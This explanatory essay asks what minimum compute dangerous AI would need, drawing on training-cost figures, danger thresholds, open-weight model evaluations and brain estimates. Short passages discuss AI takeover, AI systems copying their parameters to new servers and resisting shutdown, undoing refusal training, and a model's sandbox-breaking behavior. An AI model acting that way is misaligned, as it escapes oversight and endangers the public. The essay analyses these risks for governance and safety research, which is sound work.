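# Lower bounds on the compute needed for dangerous general AI

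## What would a lower bound on compute tell us?

Compute is the arithmetic that computers carry out to build and run an AI system. The leading AI companies train a single system for months on tens of thousands of specialised chips. A lower bound on compute would be an amount below which nobody could produce a system of a given ability, whatever method they used. Dangerous systems are those able to do serious harm, for example by helping people build weapons or by overpowering governments. A lower bound for these systems would tell us whether they will always need industrial-scale facilities or could one day run on a home computer.

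The question predates today's AI. *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) notes that Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil forecast the arrival of AI by asking when computer hardware would equal the brain. The brain is still a main source of evidence, since everything it does takes about 20 watts. Researchers can now also measure how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of AI ability has been falling, and ask what limits mathematics and physics place on any computation.

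### Counting compute

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each one is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. FLOP is a total, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.

Modern AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text or image it receives. Training finds good values for the parameters. The computer starts with random values, runs the network on some examples, measures how wrong the output was, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong, and repeats. Training therefore requires running the system many times. Carlsmith's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the company DeepMind that played about 5 million games of Go during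 its training. The result of training is software that nobody would have known how to write by hand. After that, the parameters can stay fixed, and using the system only requires running it, which engineers call inference.

For language models there is a handy rule of thumb. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so running a model with N parameters costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training costs about three times as much per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. Training on D tokens thus comes to

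training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

(Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. For those, N is the number in use.)

Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. When a developer discloses neither, Epoch often estimates compute from the model's test scores. These estimates are rougher, and were off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried the method on models whose compute it already knew.

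Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train (21 followed by 24 zeros). It based this estimate on the training hardware and the length of the run, and labels it low-precision. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There may well be larger runs that nobody has publicly estimated. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI’s latest*, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA said that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was trained on 100,000 of NVIDIA's chips. The number of chips alone doesn't tell us how many FLOP the run used, but 100,000 chips no faster than NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, would match Grok 4's total in about two months at full speed.

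NVIDIA (2022) gives the H100 a peak speed of about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. For the RTX 5090, a top-end gaming card, NVIDIA gives 209.5 trillion in the same format. Some published figures for these chips are twice as high. NVIDIA's product page for the H100, for instance, lists 1,979 trillion, but that figure applies only to networks where many of the parameters are zero, so the chip can skip them.

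| | Size or speed | FLOP in one year at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | – |
| Training run of Grok 4 (largest published estimate) | about 5 × 10^26 FLOP | – |
| H100 data-centre chip | about 10^15 FLOP/s | about 3 × 10^22 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s | about 7 × 10^21 |

At peak speed, one H100 would need about 670 years to do GPT-4's training computation, and one gaming card about 3,200. Both figures are too low, because in practice a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. At 40 percent of its peak speed (a figure chosen for illustration), the gaming card would need about 8,000 years.

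OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days by using many chips at once. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025, a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month. Each run still takes the same number of FLOP but less time, so FLOP are a better measure than days or dollars for comparing methods from different years.

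### Discovering, training and running

The question "How much compute does this ability take?" has at least three answers, one for discovering a method, one for training a system with it, and one for running the trained system.

Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a good example because its size, 405 billion parameters, is public. Epoch estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the rule above, running it takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so an answer of a thousand tokens (about a page and a half) takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. Training therefore used as much compute as about 47 billion such answers. Even if one copy of the model wrote ten tokens a second continuously for a year, it would use only about 1/150,000 of the training compute.

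Running a model also requires enough memory to hold its parameters. At two bytes each, Llama's parameters take up 810 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and an RTX 5090 has 32, so loading the model without compression takes eleven of the data-centre chips or twenty-six of the gaming cards. Together, those chips can do far more arithmetic than one slow reader could use. Running compute therefore has to include memory as well as FLOP/s, because a comparison on FLOP/s alone can make a home computer look more capable than it is.

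The pattern holds beyond this one model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip in the table) to train but only a few to run. This gap can shrink. Developers have found that many models do better when they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Barnett treats using more compute at run time as a second way to increase ability. A system that could run on a few chips might still need a thousand chips for a month to do anything alarming, and using it that way would take a lot of compute.

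The compute needed for discovery is harder to estimate. Before AI companies train a large model, they try out many training recipes, mostly at smaller scale. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes large companies putting a lot of compute into these experiments, and quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who calls them essential before a long and costly run. The need for experiments sometimes limits how far a company can scale. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* gives this as part of the reason OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model: to scale further, the company would have needed either more experiments than it had the compute or time for, or data that it did not have.

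A technique can be discovered once and then used by others without repeating the research. Epoch AI points out that if a new technique is easy to replicate, a second laboratory catches up shortly after the first one's breakthrough, and people with much smaller computers can use it later. Similarly, a model can be trained once and then copied, because the finished model is a file. According to Barnett, the parameters of the top openly published models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The compute someone needs therefore depends on what they already have. The first developer needs compute for discovery, training and running the model, a rival who has learned the method needs it for training and running, and someone who has downloaded or stolen the finished model needs it only for running.

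### A price, a sufficient budget and a floor

Even with the ability and the type of compute fixed, people mean different things by "the compute it takes". Carlsmith offers an analogy. Someone wants to build a bridge across the local river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. They know of only one such bridge, so they count its bricks. (If it turns out to be a steel bridge, they have to estimate how many bricks could replace the steel, which is closer to the position of anyone who compares a brain with a computer.) Suppose they count 100,000. They now know that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not that 100,000 are necessary. They have studied only one bridge and have not worked out how efficient a bridge could be, and a better engineer might need only half as many bricks, or a hundredth.

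The number of bricks in a working bridge shows how many are enough to build one. The number a local builder would say he needs today is a separate quantity, which depends on what local builders know. A lower bound is a proof that no bridge across this river could stand with fewer than a certain number of bricks.

Let C be the minimum compute needed for some ability, over every possible method, including those nobody has found. If a system with compute budget B has the ability, then C ≤ B. An existence proof can therefore give only an upper bound on C, however small B is. A lower bound would have the form C ≥ L. People who say the brain gives a "lower bound" on the compute for intelligence have usually confused the two, because the brain can show only that some budget is enough.

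Like any other working example, the compute used to train an existing model sets an upper bound on C, often a loose one. Epoch's newsletter defines progress in AI software as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same level of ability, whether through better algorithms or better data. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, came after GPT-4.5 and took less compute to train. When the compute needed falls, that is good evidence that the earlier amount was above the minimum, but it doesn't tell us how much further the amount will fall.

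Proofs of the remaining kind do exist for simpler tasks, such as sorting ten names into alphabetical order by comparing two at a time. The names can be in 3,628,800 possible orders. Each comparison has only two outcomes, so twenty-one comparisons can distinguish at most 2^21, or about 2.1 million, orders. Any method that always works, including any not yet invented, must therefore sometimes use at least twenty-two comparisons. The proof works because the task and the permitted steps are exactly defined. "Do what a skilled scientist does" has no such definition, and nobody has proved a comparable lower bound for it that is large enough to matter in practice. Carlsmith found throughout his work on the brain that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than to show that it is required.

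### Why the minimum matters

Some proposals for controlling AI assume that large computers are few and easy to find. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines a plan in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. He says this assumes that advanced models can come only from large, monitored clusters and that anything trained below the limit is harmless. If one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, he writes, control through compute would probably become infeasible. For a pause of a few years, it may be enough that dangerous models need a lot of compute today, provided that the requirement does not fall too quickly. A permanent arrangement would need either a high lower bound, which nobody has shown to exist, or some way to stop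 people from finding methods that need less compute. Barnett's plan includes limits on research for that reason. A single convincing existence proof that a small amount of compute is enough would rule out a high lower bound, but it would not tell us how many years or decades finding the method might take.

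## Which capabilities would make a cheap AI system dangerous?

The minimum compute needed for dangerous AI depends on which abilities make it dangerous. People who worry about dangerous AI have quite different abilities in mind, so it helps to separate four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the system can do | What else the harm requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons help | Help people build weapons that could kill very large numbers | People willing to do it, materials, a place to work |
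| AI research | Do the work of the researchers who improve AI | Compute for experiments and for training the next system |
| Human level | Match a skilled person across all cognitive work | Probably many copies |
| Takeover | Overpower governments and other human institutions | Opponents who are weaker |

The table has no separate row for hacking. When a person directs it, hacking is most like weapons help, because an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill people. Any route to takeover would probably involve hacking too.

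Some of these abilities include others. A system that matches skilled people at all cognitive work can, by definition, do AI research, and it could give the same advice as a skilled weapons scientist. The minimum compute for either ability therefore can't exceed the minimum for human level. It may be much lower, because a specialist system can leave out most of what people know. The minimum for takeover could be higher or lower than the minimum for human level. Takeover might require many human-level copies or a far more capable system, but a system that was excellent at hacking and persuasion and poor at everything else might conceivably manage it.

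*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) shows how little compute a specialized system can need. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, a general language model from the same year. An RTX 5090 gaming card running at peak speed could do that much arithmetic in under six days. Pilz and colleagues think similar design tools could matter a great deal to someone making a weapon, though AlphaFold itself is not a weapon. If such narrow tools count as dangerous, a home computer may already provide the minimum compute needed. A general system that could talk a beginner through the work would probably need more, but nobody knows how much more.

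### Systems that lead to something worse

Barnett sets the bar far below takeover. He calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if at least one of these is true:

- It can cause catastrophic harm directly.
- It can substantially help people develop a system that causes such harm.
- Someone could modify it so that it causes such harm.
- Someone could modify it so that it helps develop a system that does.

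His reason is that once any such system exists, a government that wants to hold AI back has to police the small computers that can run it as well as the large ones that can train it. The definition also lowers the minimum, because a system needs to meet only whichever of the four conditions takes the least compute.

How much the modification clauses lower the bound depends on how much modification they allow. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone who has the parameters can often undo this training easily. Turning a model that refuses into one that helps can therefore take very little extra compute. At the other extreme, someone with a large enough cluster could "modify" any network into any other of the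 same design by retraining every parameter. The definition separates dangerous systems from others only if it limits the compute used for modification, and that compute should then count toward the total.

Helping with AI research could be the way to meet Barnett's definition that takes the least compute. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that soon after a system can replace anyone who does research remotely for a leading AI company, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so a cluster that trained a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B in 100 days could then run about half a million copies of it.

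Those copies would look for methods that let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, which would then find further improvements. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, and later ones take more work. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, progress keeps speeding up without new chips. Eth and Davidson compare the past growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers and conclude that this condition probably holds. If it does, the initial system would need only the ability to do AI research, and far more capable systems could follow within months.

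One objection is that AI researchers need compute for experiments. Eth and Davidson count this among the main obstacles, along with the months it can take to train each new generation of AI systems. They answer that better methods also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can run more of them.

That answer works better for a company with a large cluster than for someone at home. In a week at peak speed, one gaming card can perform about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP for an experiment, or 1/170,000 of GPT-4's training compute, and that assumes the automated researcher runs on another machine. Some ideas that work at that scale will carry over to large models and some won't. This route therefore takes compute for experiments and for training whatever the researcher designs, as well as for running the researcher. An automated researcher that needs little compute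 to run might be fairly harmless if it has none for experiments.

### One copy, a thousand or a million

If human-level AI is dangerous, the danger has to come from people's ability to copy software, speed it up, and have the copies work closely together, none of which they can do with a brain. A system that matched one skilled person and ran on one computer would add roughly one worker to a world that already has about eight billion people, none of whom is a catastrophe on their own.

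Each of these capabilities requires compute to run. Suppose a copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of one H100. Carlsmith thought this was more likely than not to be enough to match a brain. For a lower estimate, a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B writing ten tokens a second needs about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, though Llama is nowhere near human level and only its size matters for this estimate. A copy running continuously works 8,760 hours a year, as much as four or five full-time employees.

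| Copies | Equivalent in full-time employees | H100s needed at 10^15 FLOP/s per copy | H100s needed at 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 4 | 1 | 11, to hold the parameters |
| 1,000 | about 4,400 | 1,000 | 11 or more |
| 1,000,000 | about 4.4 million | 1,000,000 | about 8,000 |

These figures assume peak speed, and the brain-based column leaves out memory, so the real numbers would be higher. In the last column, a thousand copies need little more hardware than one because copies on the same chips can share one set of parameters, though each copy still needs some memory for the text it is working on.

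A trained AI system can be copied without further training, whereas every new person takes two decades to become a skilled adult. Each copy still needs compute to run, so the rows of the table differ in how much running compute they require. One copy gives a criminal the equivalent of a small staff. A thousand copies amount to a large research institute and, on the brain-based figure, need a data centre. A million would need ten times the number of chips that NVIDIA's head gave for training GPT-6 Astra, though fewer if the chips were newer than the H100.

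Running one copy of an AI system ten times as fast costs about as much as running ten copies, since each word takes the same number of operations. Ten copies can search ten sets of documents at once, while one fast copy can do a year of reasoning in five weeks, even when every step depends on the one before. Neither approach shortens experiments that have to wait for cells to grow.

Coordination takes compute because a model has to process every token it reads, and reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one. Suppose each of a thousand copies writes a daily report of 1,000 tokens, and all the others read it. Each copy then reads about a million tokens a day, slightly more than the 864,000 it could write in a day at ten tokens a second. With a million copies, each would have to read a billion tokens a day, over a thousand times what it could write. Large groups of copies would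 therefore need summaries, managers and a division of labour, as human organisations do. One advantage they would have is that every copy starts with the same knowledge and skills.

Small groups of AI agents can already develop working cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model could use up to 64 subagents to look for unknown security flaws in a web browser. In 29 hours, the model produced a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours.

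A human-level system that needed little compute would thus give the most power to whoever owned the most chips, unless the system could use other people's chips. Barnett considers systems that could obtain computing power, copy their parameters to new servers and adapt when people try to shut them down. He adds that some of these systems might spread widely and still be incapable of large-scale harm. If one were capable of it, we could infer little from the computer it started on about how much compute it would eventually have.

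### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

Whether a million copies of an AI system could take over depends on the opposition they face. They might be formidable in a world without other AI, but much less so if governments were running a hundred million copies of the same system.

An absolute threshold is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through a particular procedure. Reaching it takes a single minimum amount of compute, C, and the compute people need falls towards C as methods improve. A relative threshold is a lead over somebody else. The threshold for takeover is relative, because a system has to be stronger than the institutions it would overpower, and those institutions can use AI too. The compute required rises whenever the defenders add more compute, so no fixed number of FLOP can be the minimum for takeover.

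Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper to reach. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test, for instance, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance. Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for every ability a thousandfold. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^23, and many more people could afford it. But a company that can afford 10^26 FLOP could now build what would have taken 10^29 with the old methods, so it would stay ahead of the small developers who reach its former level.

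The gap grows when leading companies raise their spending faster than everyone else or keep their best methods secret, and it shrinks when a company publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them. Pilz and colleagues assume at first that a new method helps everyone equally, which may not be true. They generally expect the largest owners of compute to encounter each dangerous ability first. Those owners would then have some time to prepare, and they could use their stronger models to find weaknesses before people with weaker models do.

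Software security offers some support for this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. He says his colleagues have spent the year repairing flaws with successive Anthropic models, that each round has left fewer and subtler flaws, and that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, roughly doubled the previous version's discovery rates. Firefox therefore still contained many flaws for the new model to find after Mozilla had repaired it with an earlier one. Defenders can stay ahead this way only if they get each new model before attackers do and users install the repairs.

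The argument fails where extra ability is of little use to the defender, sometimes because ability has reached a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer owner gains almost nothing from better software, and everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues point out that the richer owner can still run more or faster copies, which would help with a job like watching a network for intruders.

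Even having more capable AI may not help defenders when attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues' main example is biotechnology. A very capable protein predictor might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone had developed with a somewhat weaker one. People would also have to test, manufacture and distribute the cure, and more compute does little to speed that up. The threshold for this kind of danger is close to absolute, because the danger arises once ordinary people can afford the system, however much compute governments own by then. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to act early against the spread of such capabilities.

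### Where systems stood in late 2026

AI companies have defined their own danger levels. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first model the company has placed at that level. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. Besides the browser attack, OpenAI cites one in which Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The outside evidence is more mixed. The security company Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

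OpenAI says it treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. High means that a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Astra passed the warning level on three of four tests when its refusals were counted as correct answers, but OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI judged that Astra falls short of Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole engineering process without a person. Astra does not reach High in AI self-improvement. It solved 78 percent of a set of debugging problems from OpenAI's research, which is below the company's indicative level.

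Anthropic uses a different scale. It decided that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, its threshold for help with new biological and chemical weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes from the assessment behind this. Expert teams used the model to write reports, and graders estimated that reproducing them without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic about weapons and disagrees about AI research, where the company also found its threshold uncrossed. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. (METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in ability.)

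Companies set these levels as policy and revise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for both automated AI research and new weapons. Anyone asking for the minimum compute needed to reach a threshold would have to specify which version they meant.

A company can also cut off dangerous users if they reach the model through its servers. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic cut off scientists in September 2026 whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. Nobody can cut off users of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones therefore matters a good deal.

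AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking by giving models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and having them attack simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump that closed models made in April 2026.

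*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the UK institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3, the next strong open-weight model, got to step 17 of the same attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, against six or seven for the best closed models. In a separate test on 41 known browser flaws, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a complete success shows only that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has a way in.

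The lag measures how long people wait for a finished model, which can then be cheap to run. AISI put the cost of one attempt at the network attack at about $85 for the closed models it used for comparison, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Owning the hardware is harder, because Barnett puts the largest open models at about a terabyte, and the parameters alone would fill the memory of more than thirty gaming cards.

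The best evidence on whether AI can help people make weapons comes from a laboratory experiment. Language models do very well on written questions about biology, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates them above PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the models help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted, without instruction, five tasks that together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

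Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

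So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Before it began, experts and experienced forecasters expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the others to finish. The models often gave wrong answers when a task required exact genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hands-on work is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

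The trial therefore does not show that a general model can take a beginner through this kind of work. It doesn't establish a lower bound on compute either, because better models have come out since, and Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst case. They also supplied the laboratory and materials. Someone working alone would have to find these, and reducing the compute needed would not make them cheaper.

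## How much computation does a human brain do on 20 watts?

The 20-watt figure comes from measurements of how much oxygen the brain takes from the blood. Kety and Schmidt (1948), in *The Nitrous Oxide Method for the Quantitative Determination of Cerebral Blood Flow in Man*, measured blood flow through the brain by having healthy young men breathe a little nitrous oxide, and compared the oxygen in the blood going in and coming out. The men's brains used about 3.3 millilitres of oxygen a minute for every 100 grams of tissue, or about 46 millilitres a minute for a 1.4-kilogram brain. Burning glucose, the brain's main fuel, releases about 21 joules per millilitre of oxygen, so a brain that size uses about 970 joules a minute, or 16 watts.

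Twenty watts is therefore a round number and slightly high. Brains also range in post-mortem weight from about 1.0 to 2.0 kilograms, which would mean 12 to 23 watts at the same rate of oxygen use per kilogram. This uncertainty about power is much smaller than the uncertainty about computation, where careful estimates differ by factors of thousands or millions.

People estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same mental work as the brain, because the brain itself doesn't perform floating-point operations. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and looked for a number that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough, which in practice is often the harder requirement.

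He used four methods, based on the signals between brain cells, parts of the brain that software can imitate, the brain's energy supply, and its internal communications.

### Counting signals between neurons

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that send and receive signals. When the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along a fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There, the spike can release chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. Some synapses have a larger effect than others, and the size of these effects changes as the brain learns, much like the parameters of an artificial neural network.

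Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method. It assumes that anything happening inside a cell matters to behaviour only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The basic calculation is

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike.

His low and high figures are

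10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

The number of synapses comes from multiplying roughly 100 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The firing rate is harder to estimate because electrodes tend to miss the quieter cells, but the brain's energy supply limits how high it can be. Carlsmith cites Lennie (2003), who estimated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, was 0.16 per second. Several older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed around 100 per second, which by itself makes them 100 to 1,000 times higher than Carlsmith's.

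One FLOP per spike might be enough because a spike at a synapse raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage by some amount, and a computer can model that with one addition. The addition needn't be very precise. Estimates of how much information a synapse's strength carries run from a fraction of a bit to about five bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would do. But a real synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds, and one researcher allows 40 FLOP per spike to capture this. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 covers that and leaves some room for other complications.

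A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to check every neuron every millisecond, while it only has to update a synapse when a spike arrives. A very simple rule applied every 10 milliseconds would take about 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A standard simplified model of a neuron takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged atoms through the membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, or 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thinks this last model is more detailed than the task requires.

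The estimate also has to include learning and the brain's slower forms of signalling. Many of the changes in learning are rare compared with spikes. In adult mice, for example, only 3 to 5 percent of the tiny outgrowths that carry many synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Some methods for training artificial networks roughly double the compute needed to run them, and several experts told Carlsmith that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike was a reasonable allowance for learning. Neurons also release chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue, and other brain cells, the glia, seem to process information too. Most of these signals are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted than spikes. Carlsmith guesses that they add little to the total, though he calls his review of them cursory. He rounds to the nearest factor of ten, so the range stays at 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

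### Where the count could go wrong

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. If a computer had to update every synapse every millisecond, even one FLOP per update would bring the total to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, and the low end of that is the top of Carlsmith's range.

Individual neurons might also do more computation than the simple models assume. Each one receives most of its signals on dendrites, branching fibres that can produce spikes of their own. Carlsmith discusses an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020), who trained an artificial network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. Running one for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the effect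 of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network with one hidden layer was enough.

This is the best single piece of evidence for a very high number, but it has several weaknesses. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network could probably model the neuron. They also tried to predict the exact timing of each spike and the voltage in between, which may be more than the brain relies on. And something can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a single living neuron to do something that normally takes a network of this size, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that the simple models are wrong.

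The count could also be far too high. Suppose someone who didn't understand computers applied the mechanistic method to NVIDIA's V100, an older data-centre chip. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, which can each switch about 10^9 times a second, so counting each switch as one FLOP would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. The method would overestimate its speed by a factor of 200,000, because it takes many transistors to carry out one useful operation.

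Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, makes the same point with the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 million clock ticks a second. A programmer trying to copy its behaviour perfectly struggled to make his software keep up on a PC running at 3 billion ticks a second. Less exact copies had played the same games in the 1990s on PCs running at 25 million. If the brain is like this, most of the computation in a faithful model goes on details that don't affect what the brain can do. There is some evidence of redundancy in the brain. Carlsmith cites work suggesting that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons mostly varies along only about ten dimensions. Neurons are noisy, so the brain may use large groups of them to represent what a digital computer could store as one number.

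How much detail to keep is also the main question in simulating a brain. Estimates that Carlsmith collected for running a simulation at the speed of a living human brain include:

- 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that represents groups of neurons
- 10^18 FLOP/s or more for models that represent individual neurons and their spikes
- 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a model of the brain's molecules
- 10^43 FLOP/s for a model that follows the random behaviour of single molecules

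At a 2007 workshop on copying brains into computers, most attendees seemed to think that emulating a brain would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s. The attendees were not a random sample of neuroscientists. Memory can also limit a simulation. One researcher couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synapse strengths that his simulation needed, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

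More computing power doesn't guarantee that a simulation will behave like a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of FLOP/s didn't seem to be the main reason. The compute a simulation uses is therefore a poor guide to what thinking requires, because it depends on how much biology the programmer copies, and nobody yet knows how much is needed.

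### Scaling up from vision

The functional method avoids this problem by ignoring how the brain works. It takes a part of the brain whose job software can already do, measures the FLOP/s the software uses, and scales up to the whole brain.

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a good starting point for an estimate because scientists know roughly what it does. Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer could do the retina's job with about 10^9 calculations per second. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses. Scaling up Moravec's figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

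Newer models of the retina give much higher estimates. Deep neural networks that predict how its output cells respond to images can take 10^7 FLOP/s or more per cell, and the eye has about a million of these cells. The retina would then need at least 10^13 FLOP/s, and the same scaling gives 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low. He is unsure how much of the networks' computation is necessary, and the retina is more specialised and learns less than most of the brain.

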